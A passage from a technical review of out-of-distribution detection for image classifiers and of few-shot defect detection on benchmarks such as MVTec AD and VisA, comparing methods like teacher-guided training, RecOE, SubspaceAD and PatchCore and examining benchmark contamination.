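No post-hoc score can recover a difference between images that the network has removed from its features. Changing how the network trains can help, because training determines which differences reach the features.

### What single-domain training discards

Suppose a linear network receives two measurements per image. The first is close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is small random noise unrelated to the class. If training penalizes large weights, it gives the second measurement a weight of zero, because any other weight would raise the penalty without improving classification. The network then computes the same feature for an OOD image with measurements (1, 500) as for an ID image with measurements (1, 0.2).

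*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses a linear model of this kind to explain why detectors fail on networks trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. The images in such a dataset share a sensor and a visual style, which don't help to tell the classes apart, so training does not push the network to represent them. The result, which the paper calls domain-sensitivity collapse, is that the features concentrate in a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes, and the network hardly responds to a change of domain.

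The argument holds only if the discarded measurement is useless for classification. If both measurements contained the same noise, the network could subtract one from the other to get a cleaner signal, so it would keep both.

The same group had already proved an idealised version in *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), which shows that if training keeps only the information the labels require, the features contain no information about the domain. They acknowledge that real training may compress less than this and that their experiments don't measure the information directly.

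*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the collapse by effective rank, which is 4 if the variance is spread equally over four directions and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. For a ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2, although the features have 2,048 dimensions. It was close to the number of training classes on six of eight datasets. The exceptions were the images of household waste (79 for six classes) and rocks (308 for five), both of which vary a lot within a class.

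The paper also states a theorem about nearest-neighbour distance. Let *τ*² be an upper bound, for both ID and OOD images, on the average squared length of the part of a feature outside the class subspace, and let *ε* measure how much the two groups differ inside the subspace. According to the theorem, the average shift needed to turn the ID scores into the OOD scores is at most *ε* + 4*τ*².

A simple case shows the limits of this result. If all ID features are at the same point in the subspace and all OOD features are 0.1 away from that point, perpendicular to the subspace, the scores are 0 and 0.1. The theorem allows a shift of only 0.04, because its proof mistakenly equates a distance with a squared distance. More importantly, a detector would separate the two groups perfectly. A small gap between ID and OOD scores can still allow good detection if the ID scores vary even less.

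The measurements suggest that some of the signal remains. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD features had a larger average component outside the class subspace than ID features did. The Mahalanobis score and ViM both use that component, and on images from other domains their average FPR95 was about half that of the energy score.

A low effective rank doesn't reliably predict poor detection either. In tests by Yang and colleagues on the same type of network, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 12.5% for the colon tissue classifier but 44.2% for the rock classifier, even though the rock features had a much higher rank. The rock classifier had only about 1,245 training images and classified about two-thirds of images correctly, so its features may be poor for other reasons.

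### Copying the missing structure from a teacher

The remedy in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. DINOv2 stays frozen and computes a feature *u* for each training image. The method subtracts the mean *μ* of these features and removes the directions that separate the class means:

$$u_{\text{dom}} = (I-P)(u-\mu),$$

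where *P* projects onto the span of the centred class means. A small extra network *g* must then predict this residual from the feature *h* of the classifier under training. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(g(h),u_{\text{dom}})\bigr).$$

The prediction can succeed only if *h* retains information beyond the class. After training, the user discards DINOv2 and *g*, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

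Every training image comes from the same domain, so the target describes only how images vary within that domain, for example in colour or texture. The method therefore relies on the network also responding to larger changes, such as a change of domain, once it has learned to represent these smaller ones.

The table gives average FPR95 over the eight datasets for a ResNet-50. "New class" means same-domain classes that the experimenters left out of training. Both papers treat OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

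| Score | Other domain, standard | Other domain, teacher-guided | New class, standard | New class, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |

The improvement on new classes is useful, but an FPR95 near 60% is still poor. When the classifier started from DINOv2, the Mahalanobis score hardly improved on other domains, going from 22.30% to 21.46%. The paper suggests that the student was already too similar to its teacher to learn much from it.

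Retraining did not generally reduce classification accuracy. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. The effective rank increased on seven datasets and fell on household waste, from 79 to 65. The chart that links larger gains in rank to better detection covers only five datasets and leaves out household waste, so it is weak evidence that rank explains the improvement.

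The weight *λ* affects some scores more than others. On satellite images, as *λ* varied from 0.5 to 2, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on other domains ranged from 1.80% to 4.81%, compared with 13.69% after standard training. The energy score's FPR95 ranged from 10.31% to 23.08%, compared with 50.09% after standard training.

A Mahalanobis score on DINOv2's features alone reached an FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains but 81.21% on new classes. Yang and colleagues therefore keep DINOv2 as a filter at test time. The filter flags an image if its nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2's feature space exceeds a threshold that accepts 99% of training images. A second detector scores the remaining images using the classifier's own features. When this detector also used nearest-neighbour distance, adding the filter cut average FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left it almost unchanged on new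 classes, at 64.3%.

That average leaves out the rock dataset, where a few odd training images, such as a marble countertop, pushed the threshold up. FPR95 on that dataset was 52.5%, but fell to 27.9% when the threshold accepted 98% of training images. The filter also runs a second network on every image and, by design, wrongly flags about 1% of ID images. If a system can run the second network and tolerate these false alarms, the filter probably protects it better against images from other domains than teacher-guided training does, although the two papers average over different datasets. Only teacher-guided training also improved detection of new classes.

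### One line per class

Collapse can also help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* compares two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. In a baseline with fixed classifier weights, the more collapsed layer had an average detection error of 69.49% over eight OOD sets, compared with 90.59% for the less collapsed layer. But the more collapsed layer was a much worse starting point for new classification tasks, with an average error of 84.37% compared with 57.42%.

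An earlier method makes the features of each class collapse onto a single line through the origin. Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, replace the usual softmax with

$$p_c = \frac{e^{|\cos\theta_c|}}{\sum_j e^{|\cos\theta_j|}},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class *c*. The absolute value is there because a line extends in both directions. They make the weight vectors perpendicular and fix them before training, which requires more feature dimensions than classes. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the top probability with ten classes is at most 0.23. The loss therefore stays high even for correctly classified images, and training keeps pulling their features towards the line.

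They argue that a random vector in a high-dimensional space has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line. They support this with a bound on the error of telling two Gaussian distributions apart. Suppose ID and OOD features have the same mean and the same spread along the line, but ID features spread only 1% as far perpendicular to it. With equal numbers of each, the error is at most about 7%. However, a network doesn't place OOD features at random, so training that pushes ID features onto lines may push many OOD features onto them too.

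For each class, the detector computes the first singular vector $v_c$ of the training features, the direction that best fits them. Its basic measurement is the angle to the closest class:

$$\phi(x) = \min_c \arccos\frac{|v_c^\top h|}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The sine of this angle is the length-normalised residual from the class's line, so the method is a PCA detector with one direction per class and the origin at zero. Zaeemzadeh and colleagues draw 50 slightly different sets of weights for the network, measure the angle with each, and use the share of angles below a critical value as a confidence score. The best critical value on CIFAR-10 was between 1.3 and 2 degrees.

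The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as ID data and resized Tiny ImageNet photographs as OOD data. All the AUROCs use the angle.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, one network | AUROC, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| One line per class | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| One line per class, perpendicular | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.5% |

With a single network, the special training added only 0.7 points of AUROC and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Most of the gain appeared only when the training was combined with sampling, which multiplies the computation needed to test an image by about 50.

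In 2021 the full method cut FPR95 from 45.6% with the maximum softmax probability to 7.6% on this pair, and from 79.2% to 29.4% with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Lee and colleagues' older Mahalanobis detector still had a higher F1 score in all eight image comparisons, but its settings were chosen using OOD examples. On videos of human actions, Zaeemzadeh and colleagues raised AUROC from 66.0% to 75.7% on one dataset and from 59.7% to 61.9% on another.

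### A second subspace for outliers

None of these methods trains the network on OOD images. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, adds auxiliary outliers to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. RecOE, the detector in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applies this idea to reconstruction error. It scales each feature to length 1 and learns two subspaces of equal dimension, one for ID features and one for outliers, each with its own mean. A feature's squared residuals from the ID and outlier subspaces are $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{aux}}$, respectively.

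The fitting loss adds up $E_{\text{in}}$ over ID images and $E_{\text{aux}}$ over outliers, as PCA would for each group. A hinge loss penalises images that fit the wrong subspace too well:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{ID}}\max(0,\,m-E_{\text{aux}}) + \sum_{\text{outliers}}\max(0,\,m-E_{\text{in}}).$$

With a margin *m* of 0.5, an outlier with an $E_{\text{in}}$ of 0.3 adds 0.2 to the loss, and one with 0.6 adds nothing. A third term, $\lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}}\rVert_F^2$, is zero when the two subspaces are perpendicular and grows as they overlap more. RecOE adds these terms to the classification loss and optimises the subspaces and the network together. It starts with half the directions and adds the rest in stages.

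For ImageNet-1K the margin is 5. Subtracting a mean of unit vectors from a unit vector gives a vector of length at most 2, so its squared residual can't exceed 4. The hinge term therefore never reaches zero, and the loss pushes the groups apart throughout training.

The paper scores an image by $E_{\text{aux}}-E_{\text{in}}$, where high values indicate ID data. With the sign turned, the OOD score is

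$$S_{\text{RecOE}}(x) = E_{\text{in}}(x)-E_{\text{aux}}(x).$$

The outliers were Tiny ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-21K photographs for ImageNet-1K. The table gives averages over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K. PFS also trains with outliers and separates them using the span of the classifier weights and its null space.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
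|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 69.84% | 74.82% | 84.36% | 57.44% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.56% | 95.90% | 49.54% | 88.14% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 97.53% | 61.94% | 81.58% |
| PFS | 8.95% | 95.43% | 60.19% | 83.27% |
| RecOE | 4.36% | 98.68% | 36.32% | 91.06% |

RecOE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 94.84% to 94.65%. On ImageNet-1K, the post-hoc detectors ran on a network with 68.72% accuracy, while RecOE's network reached 75.69%. Part of RecOE's lead over them may therefore come from a better classifier.

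A version that freezes the network and learns only the two subspaces gives a fairer comparison, because it has the same 68.72% accuracy. Its AUROC was 88.18%, almost the same as Mahalanobis++ without outlier data, and its FPR95 was 46.78%. Outlier data therefore helped little until the network was retrained. Retraining took 4,351 seconds per epoch on two GPUs, or nearly five hours for four epochs, while the frozen version took 449 seconds per epoch. Retraining also changes the classifier's predictions, so an approved system would need retesting.

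The outlier subspace contributed less than the retraining. On ImageNet-1K, a retrained version with only an ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.18%, compared with 36.32% for the full method. The full method's results had a standard deviation of about 2 points over three runs. Removing the hinge loss had a much larger effect, raising FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.36% to 29.19%, which is worse than ordinary outlier exposure. Removing the fitting loss raised it to 14.89%, and removing the overlap penalty raised it only to 4.77%.

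### How much depends on the outliers

RecOE's average on ImageNet-1K hides large differences between the test sets. The table shows FPR95.

| OOD set | PCA, cosine kernel | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 67.29% | 50.15% | 7.85% |
| SUN | 75.52% | 66.23% | 30.67% |
| Places | 82.49% | 76.08% | 51.69% |
| Textures | 8.31% | 5.71% | 55.08% |

The gain on iNaturalist may arise because the outliers resemble the test images, since ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of plant. On Textures, where post-hoc residual scores perform best, RecOE accepts about half of the OOD images as in-distribution, and PFS accepts 60.21%.

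Subtracting the two errors may be part of the reason. Suppose an ID image has an $E_{\text{in}}$ of 0.3 and an $E_{\text{aux}}$ of 0.5, and an OOD image that resembles neither group has errors of 0.7 and 0.9. Both get a score of −0.2, even though the ID subspace reconstructs the OOD image much less well, a difference that an ordinary residual would show.

RecOE also had a worse AUROC than ordinary outlier exposure when the outliers came from a narrower source. With 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, its AUROC was 80.78% against 85.78%, though its FPR95 was better, at 63.57% against 69.17%. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes this as evidence that the method doesn't depend solely on diverse outliers. The lower AUROC suggests that it depends on them considerably, but the test also changed the ID classes, so it doesn't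 isolate the effect of the outliers.

Teacher-guided training doesn't require choosing outliers, but it still depends on outside data, because its teacher, DINOv2, was trained on other images. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2 on two kinds of image they assumed it had not seen, using chest X-rays as OOD data for a colon tissue classifier. Nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2's frozen features had an FPR95 of 0.1%, so at least for this pair, the teacher could distinguish OOD images in domains outside its training data.

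## From reconstruction to pretrained embeddings in defect inspection

The filter by Yang and colleagues uses features from a frozen DINOv2 instead of features learned from the task's own images. Defect inspection has also moved toward pretrained features since about 2020. A factory usually has many photographs of good parts and few of defective ones, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance. The detector therefore learns from good parts alone, and must then flag defective parts and mark where the defect is. Good parts are the ID data and defective parts are OOD, although a defect may change only a few pixels of an otherwise familiar image.

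### MVTec AD and its scores

Researchers used to test such detectors on MNIST or CIFAR-10 by treating one class as the anomaly, which *MLF-SC* (2021) calls an unnatural use of data made for classification. In 2019 MVTec Software published MVTec AD, a set of realistic inspection photographs covering ten kinds of object, such as screws and bottles, and five textures, such as carpet and leather. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) counts 3,629 training images, all free of defects, and 1,725 test images. *ISSTAD* (2023) notes that each category has only 60 to 391 training images. The test images contain 73 types of defect, and according to *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), each defective image has a mask marking the affected pixels.

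Image-level AUROC measures how well a score separates defective images from good ones, and pixel-level AUROC does the same for pixels. Most pixels are normal, so pixel-level AUROC can be close to 100% even when many of the flagged pixels are false alarms. If 1% of pixels are defective, and a threshold catches 90% of them while flagging 2% of the normal ones, only 31% of the flagged pixels are defective. Newer papers therefore add two measures. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes into account the share of flagged pixels that are defective. Per-region overlap (PRO) gives every defective region the same weight, so detecting a large defect can't make up for missing several small ones.

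### Why pixel autoencoders missed small defects

Early detectors compared each image with an autoencoder's reconstruction. According to *AnoViT* (2022), an autoencoder trained on squared pixel error did best among the baselines that Bergmann and colleagues tested on MVTec AD in 2019. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), Rippel, Mertens and Merhof trained one with a code of 32 numbers. Averaging its error over each image gave an image-level AUROC of 78.8%. Looking for connected regions of high error raised this to 81.8%, but they based the minimum region size on the smallest defect in the test set, which a factory wouldn't know.

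A short code can't record every detail of an image. When the code doesn't determine a detail, a network trained on squared error learns to output the average of the possibilities, so fine texture is blurred and even defect-free parts have errors along their edges. A small defect can disappear among these errors. Suppose the squared error of good images averages 0.001 per pixel and varies by about 0.0001 from one image to the next. A scratch that covers 0.1% of the image and adds a squared error of 0.04 per pixel there raises the average by only 0.00004, which is less than the normal variation. Using the largest pixel error instead of the average would give the scratch more weight, but a single badly reconstructed edge would then also raise an alarm.

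The autoencoder can also copy the scratch into its output, because it has learned to rebuild lines and edges. Then the error is small even at the scratch, and no way of combining the pixel errors can reveal the scratch.

### A Gaussian on pretrained features

Rippel and colleagues also built a detector that requires no network training. They passed images of good parts through EfficientNet-B4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and averaged the output of each of its nine levels over all image positions. They then fitted a Gaussian to the resulting vectors at each level. To stabilise the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$, they pulled it towards a multiple of the identity matrix:

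$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I.$$

Here *D* is the number of features, and a formula by Ledoit and Wolf sets *ρ*. With two features and a *ρ* of 0.1, estimated variances of 9 and 1 become 8.6 and 1.4. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, summed over the levels. This method reached 95.2% on MVTec AD, far above the autoencoder. EfficientNet-B4 fine-tuned on labelled defects reached 96.3%, though with a different training and test split.

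They tested several scores on the same features, which shows how much the choice of score matters. The table gives AUROC at the seventh level, which has 272 features.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 82.9% |
| Distance with each feature divided by its standard deviation | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis, all directions | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, directions holding the first 95% of the variance | 87.1% |
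| Mahalanobis, directions holding the first 99% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis, directions holding the last 1% | 96.1% |
| Mahalanobis, directions holding the last 0.01% | 89.6% |

Keeping only the directions with the last 1% of the variance lowered performance by 0.6 points, while dropping them lowered it by 3.3. Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The method in the last row uses about 16 directions on average, yet it beats the Euclidean distance computed over all 272 features.

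Rippel and colleagues use this result to explain why networks trained only on good parts detect defects poorly. A network can learn almost nothing from a property that hardly varies among good parts. For example, training only on images of smooth metal doesn't teach a network to represent cracks, but a network trained on ImageNet may already represent them because cracks and similar lines help distinguish other things.

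Pretrained features alone were not enough, however. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the good examples, reached only 78.1% on features from the same network, slightly below the pixel autoencoder.

In theory, the chi-squared distribution provides a threshold for this score, as it does for T². But when Rippel and colleagues used a threshold meant to flag 0.3% of good parts, it flagged 44.7% of them, even after they had enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images. With EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, it flagged 13.5%. AUROC can be high despite these false alarms.

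### Scoring patches instead of whole images

Averaging features over an image dilutes a small defect and loses its position, so later detectors keep a separate feature vector for each patch. PaDiM (Defard et al., 2021) fits one Gaussian at each patch position and computes the patch's Mahalanobis distance from it. The method suits parts that always lie in the same place. If a good part is shifted or rotated, many patches no longer match the Gaussian at their position.

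PatchCore, by Roth and colleagues (2022), stores patch features from all the good images in a single memory bank, regardless of their position, then reduces the bank to a smaller set that still covers the variety of the original. The score of a test patch is its distance to the closest stored feature.

A memory bank works less well if it comes from very few images, because a defect-free patch may then have no close match. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) lists PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD as 83.4% with one defect-free image per category and 88.8% with four. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) also uses nearest neighbours but takes its patch features from DINOv2, and it reached 96.6% and 97.7% with one and four images.

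### Reconstruction moves into feature space

Other detectors kept reconstruction but applied it to pretrained features instead of pixels. In student-teacher methods, a student network learns to reproduce the features that a frozen pretrained teacher network computes. The student is trained only on good images, so its output should differ from the teacher's on defects, and this difference serves as the score. In a version called reverse distillation, the student receives only a compressed form of the teacher's features and has to rebuild the more detailed features from the teacher's earlier layers. The pair therefore works like an autoencoder, with the teacher as a frozen encoder and the student as the decoder.

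Feature reconstruction doesn't remove the copying problem, since a student that generalises too well also reproduces the features of defects. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) describes a reconstruction method with several simple parts, including dropout, simplified attention and a looser training objective. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the network has to restore missing information instead of copying its input. Like its predecessor *Dinomaly* (2024), the method trains one model for all categories. It reached an image-level AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 99.3% on VisA, a more varied set of 12 categories that includes circuit boards and groups of loose items.

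Such scores leave little room to compare detectors on MVTec AD. *MIAD* (2022) lists 467 good images in the MVTec AD test set, or about 31 per category. If one good image gets a higher anomaly score than every defective one, the AUROC for its category falls by about 3.2 points and the average over 15 categories by about 0.2. *Variational Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection* (2024) also argues that researchers have overused the dataset.

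### PCA on patch features

SubspaceAD, a detector by Lendering and colleagues, replaces the trained student with PCA. *FRE* had already used PCA residuals to locate defects in 2022, but SubspaceAD uses DINOv2 features and needs only a few good images. It divides each image into a 48 by 48 grid of patches and averages the outputs of seven middle layers of the largest DINOv2 network, which gives 1,536 numbers per patch. It also processes 30 randomly rotated copies of each good image, so even one image yields about 71,000 patch features.

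SubspaceAD then fits one PCA subspace that keeps 99% of the variance, and uses the squared residual as each patch's score. The image score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores, so the rest of the image doesn't dilute a small defect. The method measures length along the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance, where Rippel and colleagues found most of their signal, but it doesn't divide by the variance along each direction.

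With one good image per category, the detector reached an image-level AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA. Varying the retained share between 95% and 99% changed results by at most 0.4 points. At 100%, AUROC fell below 50%, which Lendering and colleagues take as confirmation that anomalies mainly lie in the residual. But a subspace that keeps every direction leaves only rounding error in the residual, so the detector would have failed at 100% wherever the anomalies lay.

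The subspace is also larger than the SubspaceAD paper suggests. Pröll and Hegenbart (2026), in *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, measured a median of 905 directions out of 1,536 for one-image models on MVTec AD. Storing that many directions in single precision takes about 5.6 megabytes, while Lendering and colleagues give a typical size of less than 1 megabyte. AnomalyDINO still needs far more storage when many good images are available, because it keeps on the order of a million patch features per VisA category. With all the training images, AnomalyDINO had the higher AUROC on MVTec AD (99.5% against 99.2%), and SubspaceAD had the higher AUROC on VisA (98.2% against 97.6%). One or two good images could account for the difference on MVTec AD.

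SubspaceAD can also fit its subspace to the unlabelled test images, as long as most of their patches are normal. In this setting, its AUROC on VisA was 94.1%, compared with 90.7% for AnomalyDINO. Lendering and colleagues point out that in a memory bank built from test images, a defective patch's nearest neighbour can be a similar defect, which gives the patch a low score. Rare defects that differ from each other have little effect on PCA. A defect shared by many parts could still enter the principal subspace, as the outage did in the Geant traffic data.

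### The features or the scoring rule?

On VisA with one good image, SubspaceAD scores 93.2%, 13.3 points above the published PatchCore result of 79.9%. The two detectors used different pretrained networks, so this gap doesn't show that SubspaceAD's PCA is a better rule than PatchCore's nearest neighbours. When Pröll and Hegenbart ran PatchCore on the DINOv2 features that SubspaceAD uses, it trailed by 1.6 points. With four images, the published gap is 9.4 points, but the gap on shared features was 0.4 points, less than its standard deviation over repeated runs. Most of the published lead therefore comes from the features or from how the detectors prepare the images, for example by adding rotated copies.

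The same problem affects the comparison with AnomalyDINO, which usually runs on the smallest DINOv2 network, with about 22 million parameters. SubspaceAD uses the largest, with 1.1 billion, and Lendering and colleagues found that larger networks consistently improved their own detector. The choice of layer also matters. With four good images, replacing the average over middle layers with the last layer alone lowered SubspaceAD's AUROC on VisA from 94.1% to 89.3%, a much larger change than switching between PCA and PatchCore on shared features produced.

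Rippel and colleagues found that, on fixed features, the choice of scoring rule made a difference of almost 14 points. Their weakest rule measured distance from a single mean and treated all directions alike, so ordinary variation among good parts could hide a defect. PCA and PatchCore both adapt to how good patches vary, and choosing between rules that do this seems to matter much less than choosing the features.

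The better of the two rules can depend on the features. Pröll and Hegenbart compared subspace detectors with DuoAD, a nearest-neighbour method that also weights patches using a summary of the whole image. They used features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a much smaller network than the DINOv2 one. They also tested on one viewpoint from Real-IAD, a dataset of industrial parts photographed from several viewpoints. The table gives results with one defect-free image per category. It includes their own detector, LocalSubspaceAD, which is described below.

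| Detector | Network | MVTec AD, image AUROC | VisA, image AUROC | Real-IAD, image AUROC | Real-IAD, pixel AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubspaceAD | DINOv2 | 96.0% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 44.0% |
| LocalSubspaceAD | DINOv2 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 48.7% |
| SubspaceAD | DINOv3 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 51.1% |
| DuoAD | DINOv3 | 96.6% | 92.3% | 88.2% | 51.0% |
| LocalSubspaceAD | DINOv3 | 97.0% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 56.7% |

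On DINOv3, DuoAD detected defective images better than SubspaceAD on all three datasets, although part of its advantage may come from the extra weighting. Both subspace detectors had better image-level AUROC with DINOv2 but better pixel-level AUPR with DINOv3, so comparing detectors that use different networks can favour either one, depending on the measure.

Real-IAD remains much harder than MVTec AD in this setting. With four good images, the best image-level AUROC rose to 93.0%, but the best pixel-level AUPR was only 57.4%. The corresponding pixel-level AUROC was 99.0%, which illustrates how poorly that measure reflects false alarms.

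### One subspace per kind of patch

A subspace shared by the parts of a single object has the same weakness that Ndiour and colleagues found in a subspace shared by several digits. On a pill, for example, a mark on the smooth rim can go undetected if it changes the features in a way that is normal for the embossed letters.

LocalSubspaceAD sorts the patch features of defect-free images into up to 128 groups with k-means and fits a PCA subspace to each group. A test patch's score is its smallest residual from these subspaces. With DINOv2, each subspace needed a median of about 312 directions, compared with roughly 940 for a single subspace shared by all patches, so each group's residual misses deviations in far fewer directions. On VisA, AUROC rose by 2.8 points for circuit boards and by 2.0 for images with several items, but fell by 0.7 for single objects, where the single subspace already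 reached 97.6%.

Some of the gain comes from having more subspaces. Assigning patches to groups at random improved image-level AUROC by about 0.75 points, roughly half of the full gain, but hardly helped to locate defects. Detection got worse with very few groups. With two, AUROC fell from 94.1% to 91.8%, partly because the larger subspace can reconstruct almost any patch and so often gives the smallest residual.

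Pröll and Hegenbart also added the Mahalanobis distance inside each subspace, the counterpart of T², which changed every measure by at most 0.12 points. Dividing each group's residual by that group's own noise variance lowered their PRO-based measure by 81 points with one good image and DINOv3, because small groups give very unreliable estimates of the noise. Using a single estimate pooled over all groups avoided this.

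### Missing and misplaced parts

Patch detectors that ignore position can miss a defect in which every patch looks normal. If a transistor is missing from its circuit board, the exposed board may look like the board visible in good images. With one good image, SubspaceAD's PRO was 68.9% on the transistor category, compared with an average of 94.5% over all categories. MVTec LOCO AD, a separate dataset of 3,644 images of five kinds of object, includes such "logical" anomalies alongside scratches and dents.

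The rotated copies can cause a similar error, because they make any orientation count as normal. A transistor in the wrong orientation is defective, so Lendering and colleagues left out the rotations for that category. Including them lowered AUROC with one good image from 96.6% to 89.1%. Setting up the detector therefore required knowing which changes count as defects, in addition to having good images.

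## What the benchmarks show

In defect inspection, changing the pretrained network often mattered more than changing the scoring rule. In broad comparisons of OOD detectors for image classifiers, the ranking of detectors also depends on the network, as well as on its training and the OOD images. Residual scores, distance scores and combined scores such as ViM each lead in some of these comparisons.

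### A shared benchmark and its errors

Papers that introduce a detector usually choose their own networks and OOD sets, which makes their results hard to compare. The OpenOOD project provides common networks and OOD sets. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues extended it to ImageNet-1K and to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. Its public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, opened in June 2023 and covered more than 35 methods by April 2024. No detector was best on every benchmark. The 2023 results are now mainly a historical baseline because they predate detectors such as NNGuide and Mahalanobis++.

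Errors in a common test set also affect every paper that uses it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in 59.5% of the images they checked from Places and in 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs. Some of this is because the categories themselves overlap. Most fungi in Species, for example, fit the ImageNet class "mushroom". The rate was 41.6% for SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

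ID images mislabeled as OOD can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose 60% of an OOD test set shows ID objects. Detector A accepts 90% of those images and 20% of the true OOD images, so its measured FPR95 is 62%. Detector B can't tell the two groups apart and accepts 60% of each, so its measured FPR95 is 60%. B ranks slightly higher, although A is much better at rejecting true OOD images.

Removing the contaminated images from samples of Species lowered the FPR95 of a vision transformer by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability. On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points, respectively. The contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's lead look smaller than it was.

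OOD test images that show ImageNet objects also distort AUROC. A detector that scored these images like ordinary ID images, and gave all the others higher OOD scores, would have an AUROC of about 70% on Places and 79% on SSB-hard. Fang and colleagues report 82.86% for energy on Places. If they used the same selection of images, energy must have given high OOD scores to many images that do show an ImageNet object, which raised its AUROC.

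Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude any image that contains an ID object, even in the background. Some users would want a detector to flag a photograph of an unknown animal even if there are oranges behind it, but a benchmark that leaves such images out doesn't have to decide whether a detector should flag them.

### NINCO and the effect of pretraining

"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" introduces NINCO, a replacement for earlier test sets, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Every image was inspected, and any that showed even part of an ImageNet-1K object were removed, along with ambiguous cases. The paper tests eleven detection methods on a large set of networks, calculating FPR95 for each class and averaging over the classes.

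The table shows this average for four kinds of network, with and without pretraining on a larger dataset. ImageNet-21K has about 21,800 classes. JFT-300M is a collection of 300 million images. EfficientNet-B7 was trained on it with "noisy student" training, in which a network learns from labels predicted by another network.

| Network | Pretraining | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | ViM |
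|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 73.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 62.7% | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| BiT | None | 78.8% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21K | 67.8% | 58.0% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 41.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 66.8% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 72.7% |
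| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 63.2% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 89.2% |

On ViT-B, ViM was no better than the softmax baseline without pretraining, but 19 points better with ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining also helped ViM much more than softmax on BiT, and somewhat more on ConvNeXt. On EfficientNet-B7, pretraining improved classification accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8% but made ViM and the Mahalanobis score much worse. Better accuracy therefore can't be the whole reason pretraining helped the other networks.

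Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. This suggests that the overlap isn't the main reason pretraining helps.

ViM had a lower average FPR95 than softmax on 17 of the 26 fine-tuned or fully trained networks. The same was true of the Mahalanobis score on 15, of nearest-neighbour distance on 10, and of the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean, on 22. By AUROC, ViM beat softmax on 22 networks. On one transformer, Swin V2 with ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViM's AUROC was 3.6 points better than softmax's but its FPR95 was 3.7 points worse. Two papers could therefore rank the same detectors differently just by emphasising different measures.

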